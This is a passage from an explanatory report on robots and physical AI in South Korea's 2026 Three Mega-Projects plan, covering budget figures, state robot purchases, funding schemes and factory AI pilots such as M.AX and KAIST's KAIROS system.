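# Robotics investment in South Korea's $880 billion AI plan of June 2026

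## What the June 2026 plan says about robots

The Three Mega-Projects are a South Korean plan for investment in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or factory equipment. President Lee Jae Myung announced the plan on 29 June 2026 at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. Reports abroad commonly put its size at $880 billion. That figure covers chip plants and data centres and includes no item for robots, although robots are central to one of the plan's three parts.

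The government announced the plan in a televised briefing. That morning, 뉴스토마토's *이 대통령, 오늘 '3대 메가프로젝트' 공개…이재용·최태원 토론도* (2026) reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, would present the projects. Two more ministers would cover power, water and new towns, and the chairmen of Samsung and SK would describe their own investments. Hyundai Motor, LG and Doosan were due at a robotics briefing the same day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Administration to Unveil Blueprint for 'K-Robotics' Development*. Moon's *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions* (2026) reported that President Lee also promised a dedicated director inside the presidential office.

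The government supplies electricity, water, land and permits, while companies such as Samsung and SK pay for the chip plants and data centres, according to *Q&A로 보는 ‘3대 메가프로젝트’* (2026) by the accounting firm Samil PwC. The state has a larger role in robotics. It is to fund research on parts and buy humanoids for education, defence and disaster response, according to The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026). A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, meant to work in places and with tools built for people.

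### How robots depend on the chips and data centres

According to Caixin Global's summary, President Lee described the three parts as a cycle in which data from factory floors go into AI data centres and the results go back into manufacturing and robotics. In practice, the cycle starts with recordings of work, such as camera images and the movements of a machine's joints. A data centre uses the recordings to train a robot foundation model, a large AI model that covers many tasks and machines. Engineers then adapt the model to a particular robot or job, and the robot's work in a factory produces new recordings. The data centre uses memory chips, and the robot uses processor chips small enough to fit inside it.

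The Korean software policy institute SPRi defines physical AI as a system that perceives its surroundings through sensors, makes its own decisions and acts on them. The conventional robot arms already in most car plants repeat a programmed movement and need each part to be in the same place every time. In principle, a physical AI robot could pick up a part that has slipped or move to another job without a new program, and a humanoid could also take over a workstation without the production line having to be rebuilt.

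The dates do not quite fit the cycle, because the government wants its first industrial humanoids on the market in 2028 and the new data centres are due to start up in stages from 2029, according to Samil PwC. Developers of the first humanoids will therefore have to train their models largely on existing computers or ones built outside the plan. South Korea had 2.57 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, mostly for ordinary servers and cloud services, compared with 8.4 gigawatts in the first phase of the plan. The Next Web reported that the science ministry also wants to build a general-purpose world model, an AI model that predicts how a physical scene will change, once the new computing infrastructure is ready.

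### Why South Korea wants to make robots

South Korea's working-age population is shrinking, so factories cannot count on hiring more workers to raise output. SPRi lists low birth rates, the retirement of skilled baby boomers and a lack of applicants for unpopular jobs among the causes of demand for physical AI. Kim Jung-kwan made a similar case at a press conference a month before the announcement. Asia Business Daily summarized his argument in its headline, *Without AI Transformation, Manufacturing Survival Is at Risk*. Kim added that AI was meant to keep manufacturing competitive, not to replace people.

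South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This ratio, called robot density, was the highest of any country and more than six times the world average of 162. Most of these robots are conventional arms and similar machines, so robot density is a poor guide to how ready a factory is for humanoids. The count also includes robots regardless of who made them.

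South Korea is weak on that last point. Japan's economy ministry (経済産業省) published market shares by makers' home country in *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026). Japanese makers had 65.9% of the world market for industrial robots in 2022, European makers 16.1%, Chinese makers 15.1% and American makers 0.5%. The ministry does not list South Korea separately, so Korean makers had at most the remaining 2.4%. The remainder for service robots, which here include drones, was 4.3%. The figures are four years old and Chinese makers have been gaining ground, but only a very large change would make South Korea a major producer on this measure.

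Samil PwC describes the aim as a move from a country that uses robots well to one that makes them well. The economic argument is that if Korean factories need many more robots anyway, a domestic industry would keep more of the spending at home and could later export machines proven in Korean car plants and shipyards. But Korea's heavy use of robots has not produced a strong robot industry so far. At the briefing, Kim Jung-kwan raised a more immediate worry, that China already mass-produces humanoids through regional hubs.

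### The 3M strategy

The government's 3M strategy has three headings, M.AX, Master and Mass Production. 류 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트]새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇 글로벌 3강으로 키운다* described it on the day of the briefing.

M.AX is the government's name for both the conversion of manufacturing to AI and the alliance that carries it out. The alliance is older than the June plan and had over 1,000 member companies, universities and institutes by November 2025, according to Asia Business Daily. Under M.AX, the government wants developers to produce humanoids specialised for ten industries, ready for sale in 2028, and to put more than 1,000 robots a year into workplaces. It is less certain whether all of these robots would be humanoids. 류 applies the figure to humanoids, whereas Samil PwC writes of AI robots specialised by industry, which could include arms and wheeled machines. A programme of 1,000 humanoids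 a year would be substantial, while 1,000 AI robots of any kind would add little to the country's existing stock.

Master covers what robot makers need before they can build good robots. The government plans data factories for ten industries, where robots and workers will perform tasks to record training data. These are meant partly to reduce reliance on foreign robot foundation models. The government also plans a new research programme for robot hands, sensors and actuators, parts in which Korean suppliers are weak. An actuator is the motor, gear and control unit that moves a joint. The government also wants to train 10,000 robot specialists over five years.

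Mass Production covers where the robots will come from. 류 reports that the government will put fast volume production ahead of developing a technically perfect robot. One base is Saemangeum, a large area of reclaimed land on the coast of North Jeolla, where Hyundai Motor Group's investment is to start a parts cluster and a robot foundry, a plant that builds robots and parts under contract for other companies. The other is the Daegu–North Gyeongsang region in the south-east, where nearby car, shipbuilding and electronics companies could test industrial robots.

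Deploying many robots early helps physical AI, because robots at work produce the data that improve later models. But factories will not keep robots that stop the production line, and many mediocre machines could leave customers more sceptical than before. The government has tried to lower one barrier, regulation, with what Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, calls "unprecedented regulatory sandboxes". These are time-limited permits to test products that existing rules would forbid or do not cover.

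### Two rankings for 2030

The government wants South Korea to be among the world's top three in AI robots and first in physical AI as a whole, both by 2030. Headlines about the plan often treat these as one goal. Bae's (2026) article, *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*, reports them separately, with first place in physical AI near the top and the top-three target in the passage on humanoids and other AI robots. An older, similarly named goal appears in the national AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which aims to make South Korea one of the top three powers in AI generally.

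The goals of third place in robots and first place in physical AI seem to come from different parts of the programme. Kim Jung-kwan's part deals with making robots in quantity, and Bae Kyung-hoon's with AI models and the designation of physical AI as a national strategic industry. Physical AI consists largely of robots but is a wider category, so a country with strong car, ship and chip factories might hope to lead in using AI across all that equipment while others sell more humanoids.

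First place in physical AI is a much harder goal than third place in robots, since South Korea would have to overtake both China and the United States within four years rather than come in behind them. Neither Theresia nor 류 gives a measure for either ranking, and without one the government could declare success based on sales, patents, installed machines or almost any other measure. Samil PwC lists first place in its summary table but only the milder aim of joining the leading countries in its text. Some of the government's other targets are easier to check. In *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, Lee (2026) of Pusan National University's semiconductor institute lists a rise in manufacturing productivity from sixth place in the world to first, and a rise in the Korean share of the humanoid market from 1% to 20%.

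### What the totals contain

Several totals for the plan circulated within days, the largest more than three times the smallest. The $880 billion figure comes from Lee and Choi's Bloomberg article *Samsung, SK prep record spending to sustain South Korea’s AI lead*, which gives it as the equivalent of at least 1,350 trillion won.

| Total (trillion won) | Parts (trillion won) | Separate sum for robots | Source |
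|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 800 for four memory-chip plants, 550 for data centres | None | Lee and Choi |
| 1,461 | The same 800 and 550, plus 81 for chip packaging and 30 for chip research | None | Samil PwC |
| 1,558 | Only the 800 and 550 itemised | None given | Theresia |
| 4,755 | Pledges by Samsung (2,655) and SK (2,100) | None given | Samil PwC |

Of the plan's itemised sums, the 30 trillion won for research comes closest to funding robots. Bae reports that this money will be spent over 15 years on next-generation memory and on edge AI chips, which run AI models inside a device instead of in a data centre. Robots need such chips, but phones and cars do too, so the 30 trillion won is not a robot budget.

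The 1,558 trillion won in the government's own English report is harder to explain. It exceeds Samil PwC's sum by 97 trillion won. Theresia does not itemise the difference, and Samil PwC's breakdown has no matching entry. The Korean text, as reposted in Say Hi Korean's *정부, 반도체·피지컬 AI·AI 데이터센터에 1558조 원 투자···초격차 대한민국 시동* (2026), ties the figure to three regions, Honam in the south-west, Chungcheong in the centre and Yeongnam in the south-east. Samil PwC's sum is organised by industry and includes a data centre at Donghae, on the east coast, outside all three regions. The 97 trillion won difference therefore may not be a single item of investment.

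A later count by region better indicates where the extra 97 trillion won came from. Companies added to their plans at [follow-up briefings], which *삼성, 625조 투자 계획...정부 지원도 구체적으로 요청* (박, 2026) dates to 30 June, 2 July and 3 July. The Pusan briefing then put the three regions at 896, 392 and 312 trillion won. These add up to exactly 1,600 trillion, the figure Kim Jung-kwan used at a forum in November, according to *김정관 산업부 장관 “3대 메가프로젝트로 저성장 끊어내고 AI 강국으로 도약* (최, 2026). The 1,558 trillion was probably an earlier version of the same count, in which case the extra 97 trillion is a mixture of company pledges. Some of it could be for physical AI, but these accounts give no basis for assigning an amount. Even the larger count is little help with robots, because its south-western total consists of Samsung, SK and the chip-packaging company Amkor and omits Hyundai's 9 trillion won at Saemangeum.

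The company pledges of 4,755 trillion won cannot be added to these amounts, because they include many of the same projects. SK's 2,100 trillion includes 400 trillion for the south-west, which matches its half of the four chip plants, and 1,000 trillion for data centres, which overlaps with the plan's 550 trillion. Samsung's pledge also includes its own south-western plants. Samil PwC warns about this overlap and notes that both pledges include some existing investment. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a disclosure to investors on the day of the briefing, shows how much of such a total can be older business, since about 1,650 trillion of its roughly 2,450 trillion won for 2026 to 2040 is for the Yongin chip cluster and existing chip complexes. *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) nevertheless reports a plan of nearly 5 quadrillion won.

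Samsung's pledge groups robots with other investments. *삼성 2655조 투자 지도 완성···다음 전장은 '속도'* (고, 2026) divides the 2,655 trillion won into 2,030 trillion for chips around Seoul and 625 trillion for AI chips, robots, batteries and other things in the other regions.

The $880 billion total is roughly half of South Korea's 2024 GDP, which was a little under $1.9 trillion. Lee and Choi wrote that it was about 5%, and The Next Web repeated the error. The mistake may have come from spreading the total evenly over ten years, which gives about 5% of GDP a year. However, the government set no single period for the whole plan, and the data centres are due by 2029.

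The only large sum from that day directly linked to factories is not included in the itemised totals. Hong (2026), in *S. Korea to build national AI library from master craftsmen's know-how*, reported a plan to invest 20 trillion won in manufacturing AI, a wider field than robots that includes converting skilled workers' unwritten knowledge into AI models. For physical AI itself, the government promised "bold fiscal investment" in its English report but gave no amount. President Lee told officials on 2 July to give the projects top priority in the budget, according to Financial News' *Lee* (2026), and figures for public spending on robots followed with the 2027 budget.

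## Public money for robots in the 2027 budget and the plan to 2030

The South Korean government plans to spend about 5.1 trillion won on humanoids and physical AI trials between 2027 and 2030. That is about $3.3 billion at the exchange rate used for the $880 billion figure. The National Assembly has voted on only the first year of this spending, in the 2027 budget it passed on 2 December 2026. Later budgets could raise or cut the rest.

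### The August plan

Park Hong-keun, the minister of planning and budget, presented the plan on 27 August at a government council on fiscal strategy. Financial News' *The government will invest 5 trillion won in humanoids and Physical AI* (2026) gives 230 billion won for the humanoid industry by 2030 and 280 billion won for trials in eight fields. These total about half a trillion won, a tenth of the amount in the headline. *정부, 4년간 휴머노이드에 2.3조·피지컬AI에 2.8조 투자* (이, 2026) instead gives 2.3 trillion and 2.8 trillion won. *로봇 '머리부터 관절까지' 국산화…2030년 휴머노이드 양산* (김, 2026) also gives 2.3 trillion won for humanoids.

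The Korean figures are almost certainly right. Park promised 600 billion won for humanoids in 2027 alone, according to 이데일리's *박홍근 “피지컬 AI·휴머노이드 생태계에 6.7조 투입…골든타임 잡겠다* (2026), so 230 billion cannot be the total for four years. The state would also pay only 7% of the trials' 4 trillion won cost under the English figures, compared with 70% under the Korean figure of 2.8 trillion, which is much more usual for a Korean support programme. The English article probably lost a digit when converting from Korean, where large sums are written in units of 100 million and 1 trillion.

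Some of the other totals in circulation include money from companies and local governments:

| Part of the plan, 2027–2030 (trillion won) | State | Companies and local governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid industry | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Trials in eight fields | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Both | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |

The 6.7 trillion won in 이데일리's headline therefore covers the same plan, with private and local money added. *박홍근 "사람 없어 멈춘 일, 로봇이 맡는다"…정부, 피지컬 AI에 4조 투자* (김, 2026) attributes the 4 trillion to the trials alone. The 4.3 trillion in the headline *휴머노이드·피지컬AI에 4.3조 투입…혁신기업엔 최대 100억 지원* (곽, 2026) matches none of these sums.

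The humanoid money is meant to fund mass production of the 3M strategy's industrial humanoids and raise the Korean-made share of key robot parts from 45% to 80%. The government will also buy some of the robots. The trials cover two kinds of manufacturing, as well as farming, construction, logistics, ports, care and defence, so a good part of the 2.8 trillion won will be spent outside factories.

Planned government spending on humanoids stays roughly flat through 2030. After the 600 billion won for 2027, 1.7 trillion won remains for the following three years, or about 570 billion a year. Factories for mass production usually cost more than the research that comes before them, so if the government keeps to this plan, companies will have to pay for most of the factory expansion.

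A separate scheme has confusingly similar numbers. 나라경제's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), an issue of an economic policy magazine that government ministries edit jointly, describes a project to help the suppliers of large companies in robotics, shipbuilding and display manufacturing. The state is to contribute 1.8 trillion won by 2030 and the large companies 2.8 trillion, a total that the industry ministry rounds to about 5 trillion. In this scheme the 2.8 trillion is company money, and robotics is only one of the fields covered.

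In July, the science ministry also announced 1.41 trillion won over five years for AI conversion in the regions, as part of its physical AI strategy, according to 박 (2026), in *지역 AX 1조4131억원 투자…정부, 피지컬 AI '세계 1위 도약' 시동*. Some of that money may also count towards the trials in the August plan, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

### What the 2027 budget contains

The cabinet approved the 2027 budget bill on 1 September. The bill set aside 21.3 trillion won for the Three Mega-Projects and AI together, including 3.1 trillion (15%) for physical AI, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). The government wants to spend more than that on computing, with 3.9 trillion won for Nvidia processors alone.

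The bill more than tripled the physical AI budget, from 0.9 trillion won in 2026 to 3.1 trillion won in 2027. 김 (2026), in *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억*, reports the comparison from a briefing that several ministries gave to companies in October. Physical AI is a broad budget category, and the 3.1 trillion must include many programmes outside the August plan. If it covered only that plan, the government would spend three-fifths of the plan's four-year total in the first year. Humanoids account for only 0.6 trillion of the 3.1 trillion, so the trials would have to use 2.5 trillion of their 2.8 trillion won in that year.

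The table combines programmes from the October briefing with budget lines for the industry and science ministries that the broker Eugene Investment & Securities selected from the bill. Financial News' *The government will directly buy 200 units* (2026) reported the broker's list.

| Programme in the 2027 bill | 2027 (billion won) | 2026 (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical AI trials at small and medium-sized manufacturers | 172.8 | New |
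| Deployment of intelligent robots in workplaces | 80.7 | 56.7 |
| Research on a general-purpose physical AI model | about 55 | New |
| Robot data factory | 45 | New |
| Physical AI training centre | 40 | New |
| Research on robot parts and their supply chain | 37 | Not given |
| 200 humanoids for engineering colleges and research institutes | 30 | New |
| 200 humanoids for production sites | 30 | Not given |
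| Robots that sort irregular mail | 26 | New |
| Automation of cranes and other port equipment | about 15 | New |

These programmes come to roughly 530 billion won, about a sixth of the 3.1 trillion won physical AI budget. The mail sorting and port programmes among them have little to do with building a humanoid industry. Park's figure of 600 billion won for humanoids is a better measure of spending on robots in the narrow sense than the 3.1 trillion.

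Funding for the deployment of intelligent robots, an existing programme that puts manufacturing and service robots into workplaces, grows by 42%. The budget for key components of future industries rises more than fivefold, from 11.6 billion to 62 billion won, according to Financial News' *Budget for Key Future-Industry Components to Rise* (2026). It includes funding for sensors, actuators and batteries for humanoids, and may overlap with the 37 billion won for parts research.

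Older grants continue alongside the new ones. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김돈정, 2026) lists 31 robot research projects for 2026 at 5 billion won each, with terms of three to four years. They include projects on humanoid software and AI for industrial robots.

Apart from the humanoid purchases, most of the money in the table is grants, which companies do not repay. Under the programme for smaller manufacturers, for example, a factory can get up to 1 billion won over two years to try physical AI on a job that ordinary automation handles badly, or up to 2.5 billion if the job is dangerous. In both cases the state pays at most 70% of the cost, so a factory that wants the full 1 billion must find at least about 430 million elsewhere. Robot and AI developers can get 200 to 400 million won for a year of technical tests, and a factory that combines several technologies can get up to 4.5 billion over three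 years.

The programme has 340 billion won of state money for three years, enough to either fund 340 of the 1 billion won trials or equip about 75 factories at 4.5 billion won each. That is enough to find out which uses are worthwhile, but South Korea has far too many small manufacturers for such grants to equip them all. Any wider change would depend on factories buying robots with their own money after the trials.

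### What the National Assembly changed

The Assembly passed the budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. 조 (2026) reports in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* that members cut 6.2 trillion won from the bill and added 10.3 trillion, bringing total spending to 825 trillion. Spending will rise 13.3% from 2026, compared with 12.8% in the bill, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산] 825조 '슈퍼예산' 확정…지출 13.3% 늘려 내수 떠받친다*.

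Robots were not prominent in the deal between the two main parties. *與野, 2년 연속 예산안 법정시한 내 '극적 합의'* (라, 2026) lists the deal's increases, which are for childcare, schools, jobs, housing, farmers and veterans. Neither account of the vote mentions a cut to physical AI or gives a new total for it. The best figure is therefore still the 3.1 trillion won in the bill, but this has not been confirmed as the final sum.

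The 310 billion won for supplying AI robots to public bodies is a final figure. *경제8단체 "AI로봇 공공보급 환영…피지컬 AI 강국 첫걸음* (권, 2026) reports that eight business associations welcomed it the day after the vote. The amount is about five times the 60 billion won for 400 humanoids in the broker's list from September. 권 does not say how much of the difference the Assembly added and how much was already in the budgets of other ministries, such as defence. The opposition Rebuilding Korea Party complained that members had settled many undecided items in a small group that kept no minutes, so the origin of the increase may be hard to establish.

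### The state as a buyer of robots

A government purchase can be worth more to a young robot company than a research grant of the same size, because the company can show later customers that a public body has used its product.

The government's purchase plans grew quickly over four months. On 10 August officials told President Lee they would buy 700 humanoids and more than 1,000 other robots, such as four-legged ones, by 2030. Lee said this was too few to create a market and ordered a large increase, according to 양 (2026), in *700대·1000대도 부족하다"…이 대통령, 피지컬 AI 정부 구매 대폭 확대 지시*. The plan of 27 August was to buy 1,080 humanoids by 2030, including 250 in 2027, for universities and state research institutes. By December the target was about 1,400 AI robots in 2027 and 15,000 by 2030, for users including police, firefighters and the armed forces. The December figures cover AI robots in general, not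 only humanoids.

The government has not yet set aside matching money for the larger target of 15,000 robots by 2030. If the 310 billion won for 2027 covers all 1,400 robots, the government will spend about 220 million won on each. At that price, 15,000 robots would cost 3.3 trillion won, more than the 2.3 trillion won for the entire humanoid industry in the August plan. The price could fall as makers produce more, and the first year's money may include software, repairs and training. Even at a lower price, the government would have to buy about 4,500 robots a year from 2028 to 2030, over three times as many as in 2027.

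Korean humanoid researchers mainly use Chinese machines, so their work helps improve products that compete with Korean ones, according to *3대 메가프로젝트에 로봇업계도 대규모 수혜 기대* (설, 2026). The 200 Korean humanoids for research, at about 150 million won each, would give laboratories an alternative. An official at the state robot institute that will run the support told 설 that Korean makers were not ready to go straight to the world market and needed a home market first.

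Police and fire services need more reliable robots than laboratories do, because a fire crew cannot depend on a robot that stops halfway through a rescue. The business associations welcomed the chance to improve robots through use in the field, but they asked the public to be patient with malfunctions, lost connections and short working times. Public bodies might leave many of the robots in storage because of these faults.

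Robots that patrol or search buildings may do little for factories, because that work teaches them little about fitting a car part. The 200 humanoids for production sites are a closer test of the plan's industrial aim, because the government wants to measure how well they do the work and whether they are worth the cost. If they are not, more public orders would keep robot makers in business without giving manufacturers a reason to buy.

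The first sales will probably go to a few companies. Yang Seung-yoon, the Eugene analyst, expects firms with robots ready for delivery to benefit soonest. Parts makers would gain only if those firms bought Korean parts.

### Funds, loans and tax credits

Robot companies can also raise money from state-backed funds. The National Growth Fund finances strategic industries through the Korea Development Bank and other institutions. On 1 July the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, and the industry ministry met to discuss support for physical AI, according to FSC (2026). The government was then planning to put 16 trillion won into six fields, including robots and semiconductors, according to 이 (2026), in *AI로 제조업 대전환… 로봇·반도체 등 6개분야에 16兆 푼다 [피지컬AI 투자 속도]*. Only part of that would go to robot companies.

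삼일PwC경영연구원's *새정부출범 100일, 경제회복의시동을걸다* (2025) describes the fund as a source of long-term, low-interest money. Borrowers must repay the loans, so the subsidy is the difference between the fund's interest rate and what a bank would charge. The fund also makes investments, and at the October briefing an official invited physical AI companies to propose projects. The full 16 trillion should not be counted as public spending on robots, because much of it is for other industries and the state expects to recover at least some of it.

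The new sovereign wealth fund buys shares in companies in strategic industries generally, so it gains or loses with the other owners. The government's bill put 500 billion won in cash into the fund, according to 오 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 재경부, 39.7조 편성...범부처 '초혁신경제' 프로젝트 3.6조*. The industry ministry also plans a 10 trillion won industrial growth fund with private investors, but 나라경제 does not say whether that fund would lend money or buy shares.

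The Future Response Fund is a pool of public money, not a type of support. The government pays in the extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom and draws on the fund over several years for young people, training, the regions and new industries. Ministries can spend the money as grants, purchases or investments. The Assembly passed the law creating the fund together with the budget, and cut the fund's planned spending for 2027 from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won.

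Members also lowered the limit on how much of the fund's spending the government can change on its own, from 30% to 20%. Twenty percent of 39 trillion won is 7.8 trillion, more than the state's entire four-year plan for humanoids and trials, so the government could give robots much more money, or less, without a new budget. The fund also ties robot support to chip profits, so a fall in memory prices would reduce the extra tax revenue in the same years that the government wants to buy thousands of robots.

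Tax credits also cost the state money, but they appear as lost revenue rather than spending. A company invests first, then subtracts part of the cost from its tax bill. 삼일PwC경영연구원 reports wider credits for research in "national strategic technologies" and for advanced equipment, so a robot maker benefits only if its work falls within the government's definitions. 나라경제 describes a further credit for domestic production, which is meant to secure supply chains in general. These credits are worth most to large, profitable companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, because a start-up that makes a loss has no tax to reduce.

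### Robot money next to the headline total

The 5.1 trillion won of state money in the August plan equals 0.38% of the 1,350 trillion won headline total, and the 2.3 trillion won for humanoids equals 0.17%. These percentages are only size comparisons, because the headline total has no item for robots and covers a different period.

Robots look less marginal next to other public spending, as physical AI gets about 0.4% of a 2027 budget that also has to pay for pensions, schools and defence. But companies could outspend the state. Hyundai has pledged 9 trillion won at Saemangeum, and although only part of that is for robots, the total is larger than the government's plan for humanoids and trials, including the plan's private and local money.

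## Robots and AI control systems in existing factories

Two ministries are bringing AI and robots into existing Korean factories. Through its M.AX programme, the industry ministry supports AI projects at individual factories and aims to place more than 1,000 robots a year in workplaces. The science ministry funds software in Jeonbuk and South Gyeongsang that coordinates all the machines in a plant. Both efforts began in 2025, and the government later made them part of the Three Mega-Projects. The gains reported so far come from inspection cameras, welding robots, mobile carts and robot arms, not humanoids.

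### The M.AX alliance and its humanoid pilots

The industry ministry launched the M.AX alliance in September 2025. It had ten divisions, covering AI factories, manufacturing services, logistics, self-driving cars, humanoids, autonomous ships, home appliances, defence products, drug production and AI chips (The Korea Times, 2025). By August 2026 the alliance had about 1,500 members and an eleventh division, according to 비즈한국's *Beyond Semiconductors, It’s Physical AI*. Members include Samsung, Hyundai Motor, LG and Posco, as well as start-ups and universities.

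The humanoid division started with 224 companies and institutes, according to Venture Square's *에이딘로보틱스, ‘제조 AX 얼라이언스’ 참여*. Several of its robot makers had already joined the K-Humanoid Alliance, launched in April 2025. Wowtale's *‘K-Humanoid Alliance’ Launches to Lead Next-Gen Robotics Revolution* (2025) lists Rainbow Robotics, Aeirobot, Robros, Holiday Robotics, LG Electronics, Doosan Robotics and HD Hyundai Robotics among that alliance's core members. Seoul National University, KAIST (the state science and technology university in Daejeon) and three other universities contributed research teams.

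The M.AX alliance matched four of these robot makers with companies that would try out their humanoids. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Hyundai Motor, and LG Join Forces... M.AX Alliance Officially Launched* lists the partners and tasks separately, so the table pairs them by list order and each company's business.

| Robot maker | Host company | Probable task |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Robotics | Samsung Display | Replacing parts |
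| Rainbow Robotics | CJ Logistics | Sorting goods |
| Aeirobot | HD Hyundai Mipo and Samsung Heavy Industries | Welding in shipyards |
| Robros | LG Electronics | Assembling home appliances |
| Holiday Robotics | SK Energy | Operating valves in petrochemical plants |

Among these tasks, a humanoid is easier to justify for turning valves in a petrochemical plant than for sorting parcels. The valves are far apart and have handles made for human hands, so a machine that can walk and grip is useful there. Conveyors and scanners already do most parcel sorting quickly.

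The government planned more than 100 such pilots by 2027, to collect data before mass production in 2028. The ministry's account of M.AX's first year, as 비즈한국 reports it, includes no performance figures for the humanoids.

### Ten industries and an older target

The target of 1,000 robots a year predates the June plan. In September 2025 the alliance aimed to finish an AI model for industrial humanoids by 2028 and to produce at least 1,000 robots a year from 2029. The June plan has the humanoids on sale in 2028, which may bring the start forward by a year. The June target, as 류 reports it, is also for robots placed in workplaces, while the earlier one was for robots produced. The new measure is stricter because a company can produce robots that are never put to work.

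The most likely list of the ten industries that are to get specialised humanoids comes from a related programme. Park Tae-hyun, the industry ministry's official in charge of industrial AI, said in November that the ministry would start testing AI-run factories in ten industries in 2027. 황 (2026), in *산업부, 내년부터 10대 업종서 'AI 자율공장' 실증 추진*, names them:

- cars
- semiconductors and displays
- oil refining and chemicals
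- machinery and farm equipment
- home appliances
- batteries
- steel
- shipbuilding
- biotechnology
- textiles

Hwang does not connect this list with the humanoids, which may be intended for a different set of industries. For example, the list omits logistics, although CJ Logistics is one of the humanoid partners. Shipbuilding and home appliances are very likely in both sets. In August the government said it would develop specialised humanoids for shipyard tasks such as welding, and announce plans for home-appliance humanoids around the last quarter of 2026.

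### What 1,000 robots a year would add

South Korea installed about 30,000 industrial robots in 2025, 1% fewer than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in its yearly release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That made it the world's fourth-largest market. The latest figure for robots already in use is from the end of 2024. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) puts the world total at 4,663,773 and South Korea's share at 8.4%, or about 392,000 robots.

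| Measure | South Korea | 1,000 robots as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 30,000 | 3.3% |
| Industrial robots in use at the end of 2024 | about 392,000 | 0.26% |
| Manufacturing workers in 2024 | about 3.2 million | 0.03% |

The number of workers is calculated from the 2024 robot density, which was 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. That density was about a fifth higher than in 2023. A year's installations add at most about 8% to the stock of robots, so most of the increase probably comes from a change in the employment data.

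South Korea normally installs about 1,000 robots every 12 days. Adding 1,000 a year from 2028 to 2030 would increase the number now in use by less than 1%. The federation expects Korean demand to grow in 2027 as new investment by the car industry takes effect. A 3.3% rise in ordinary orders would add as many machines as the whole programme. Even if each of the 1,000 robots did the full work of one person, they would replace about one in 3,200 manufacturing workers.

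The programme is therefore far too small to make up for a shrinking workforce. Its value lies in testing products and giving Korean makers their first industrial customers. The 2027 budget prices humanoids at about 150 million won each, so 1,000 a year would bring in about 150 billion won. That is a useful sum for a young company, but it would have to support robots for ten industries, with an average of 100 in each.

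### Results from M.AX factories

M.AX has more reported results for AI in ordinary production equipment. On 4 August 2026 the industry ministry reported that productivity had risen by 30.1% and defect rates had fallen by 15.5% on average at 42 workplaces (주, 2026, *제조업 AX 효과, 생산성 30% ↑ 불량률 15% ↓*). The ministry had supported about 170 workplaces, and 비즈한국 reports that it inspected the 42 that had started early and had visible results, so these averages are weak evidence about the rest. If the other 128 workplaces gained nothing, the average productivity gain for all 170 would be 7.4%.

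In November, Park gave the same two averages for 38 "best cases" among 245 supported companies. Two different groups of factories are unlikely to match to the first decimal place, so the ministry probably reused its August result. A subheading in 황's article attributes the gains to all 245 projects, which makes the programme look far more successful than the evidence supports.

The individual cases are more informative than the averages:

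- HD Hyundai Samho, a shipbuilder, raised productivity by 50% in welding and producing rudder trunks, the housings for a ship's rudder shaft.
- Asan Sungwoo Hitech cut the time for quality inspection of electric-car battery parts by 90%.
- Hwashin, which makes battery cases, reduced defects by 20% with software that predicts when equipment will fail.
- Shinhan Diamond cut inspection time for wafer-polishing supplies by 33%.

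Much of this is inspection and maintenance, where AI analyses images or sensor data and may not need a robot. Cutting inspection time by 90% does not raise a factory's output much unless inspection was holding up the production line.

Welding robots have made a more visible difference in shipyards. *도면 읽는 로봇·1500도 쇳물 앞 AI* (안, 2026) describes a visit to a workshop at HD Hyundai Heavy Industries in Ulsan, where six robots on rails did the work of seven skilled welders who were no longer there. The robots' software reads the drawings and finds the seams to weld. 안 saw only one person in the hall. The robots are specialised arms, and rails are cheaper and steadier than legs for moving them along a hull section.

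The ministry aims to convert another 220 production processes by the end of 2026 and to have 500 AI factories by 2030. The main obstacle is that engineers have had to start from scratch at each new factory, even when another plant had already solved the same problem. The programme has produced 541 AI models, and the ministry wants to identify those that other companies could reuse, then recommend them to factories with similar needs. From 2027 to 2031, it plans to develop "full-stack" AI factories, in which one system controls production, inspection and logistics.

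### How the KAIST system schedules a factory

The science ministry started with coordination between machines. In August 2025 it chose KAIST, Jeonbuk province, Jeonbuk National University and Sungkyunkwan University to run a pilot, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Wins Bid for "Physical AI Core Technology Demonstration" Pilot Project*. That year's supplementary budget funded the pilot, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) in *수억 원대 외산 공장 솔루션, ‘국산 피지컬 AI’로 대체 본격화*.

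On 23 March 2026 KAIST demonstrated KAIROS, a factory control system. Jang Young-jae, the industrial engineering professor who led its development, thinks of the whole factory as a single robot. In 이데일리's *휴머노이드만 피지컬 AI인가* (2026), Jang argued against treating physical AI as a matter of individual machines. A faster robot does not help if it waits for parts, so the gain has to come from how the machines work together.

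KAIST's *KAIROS* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Jang, describes three connected layers. One makes decisions, one simulates the factory and one communicates with the equipment. The simulation is a digital twin, a running model of the plant that engineers update with data from the real one. Suppose a cutting machine stops unexpectedly. The system would respond roughly as follows:

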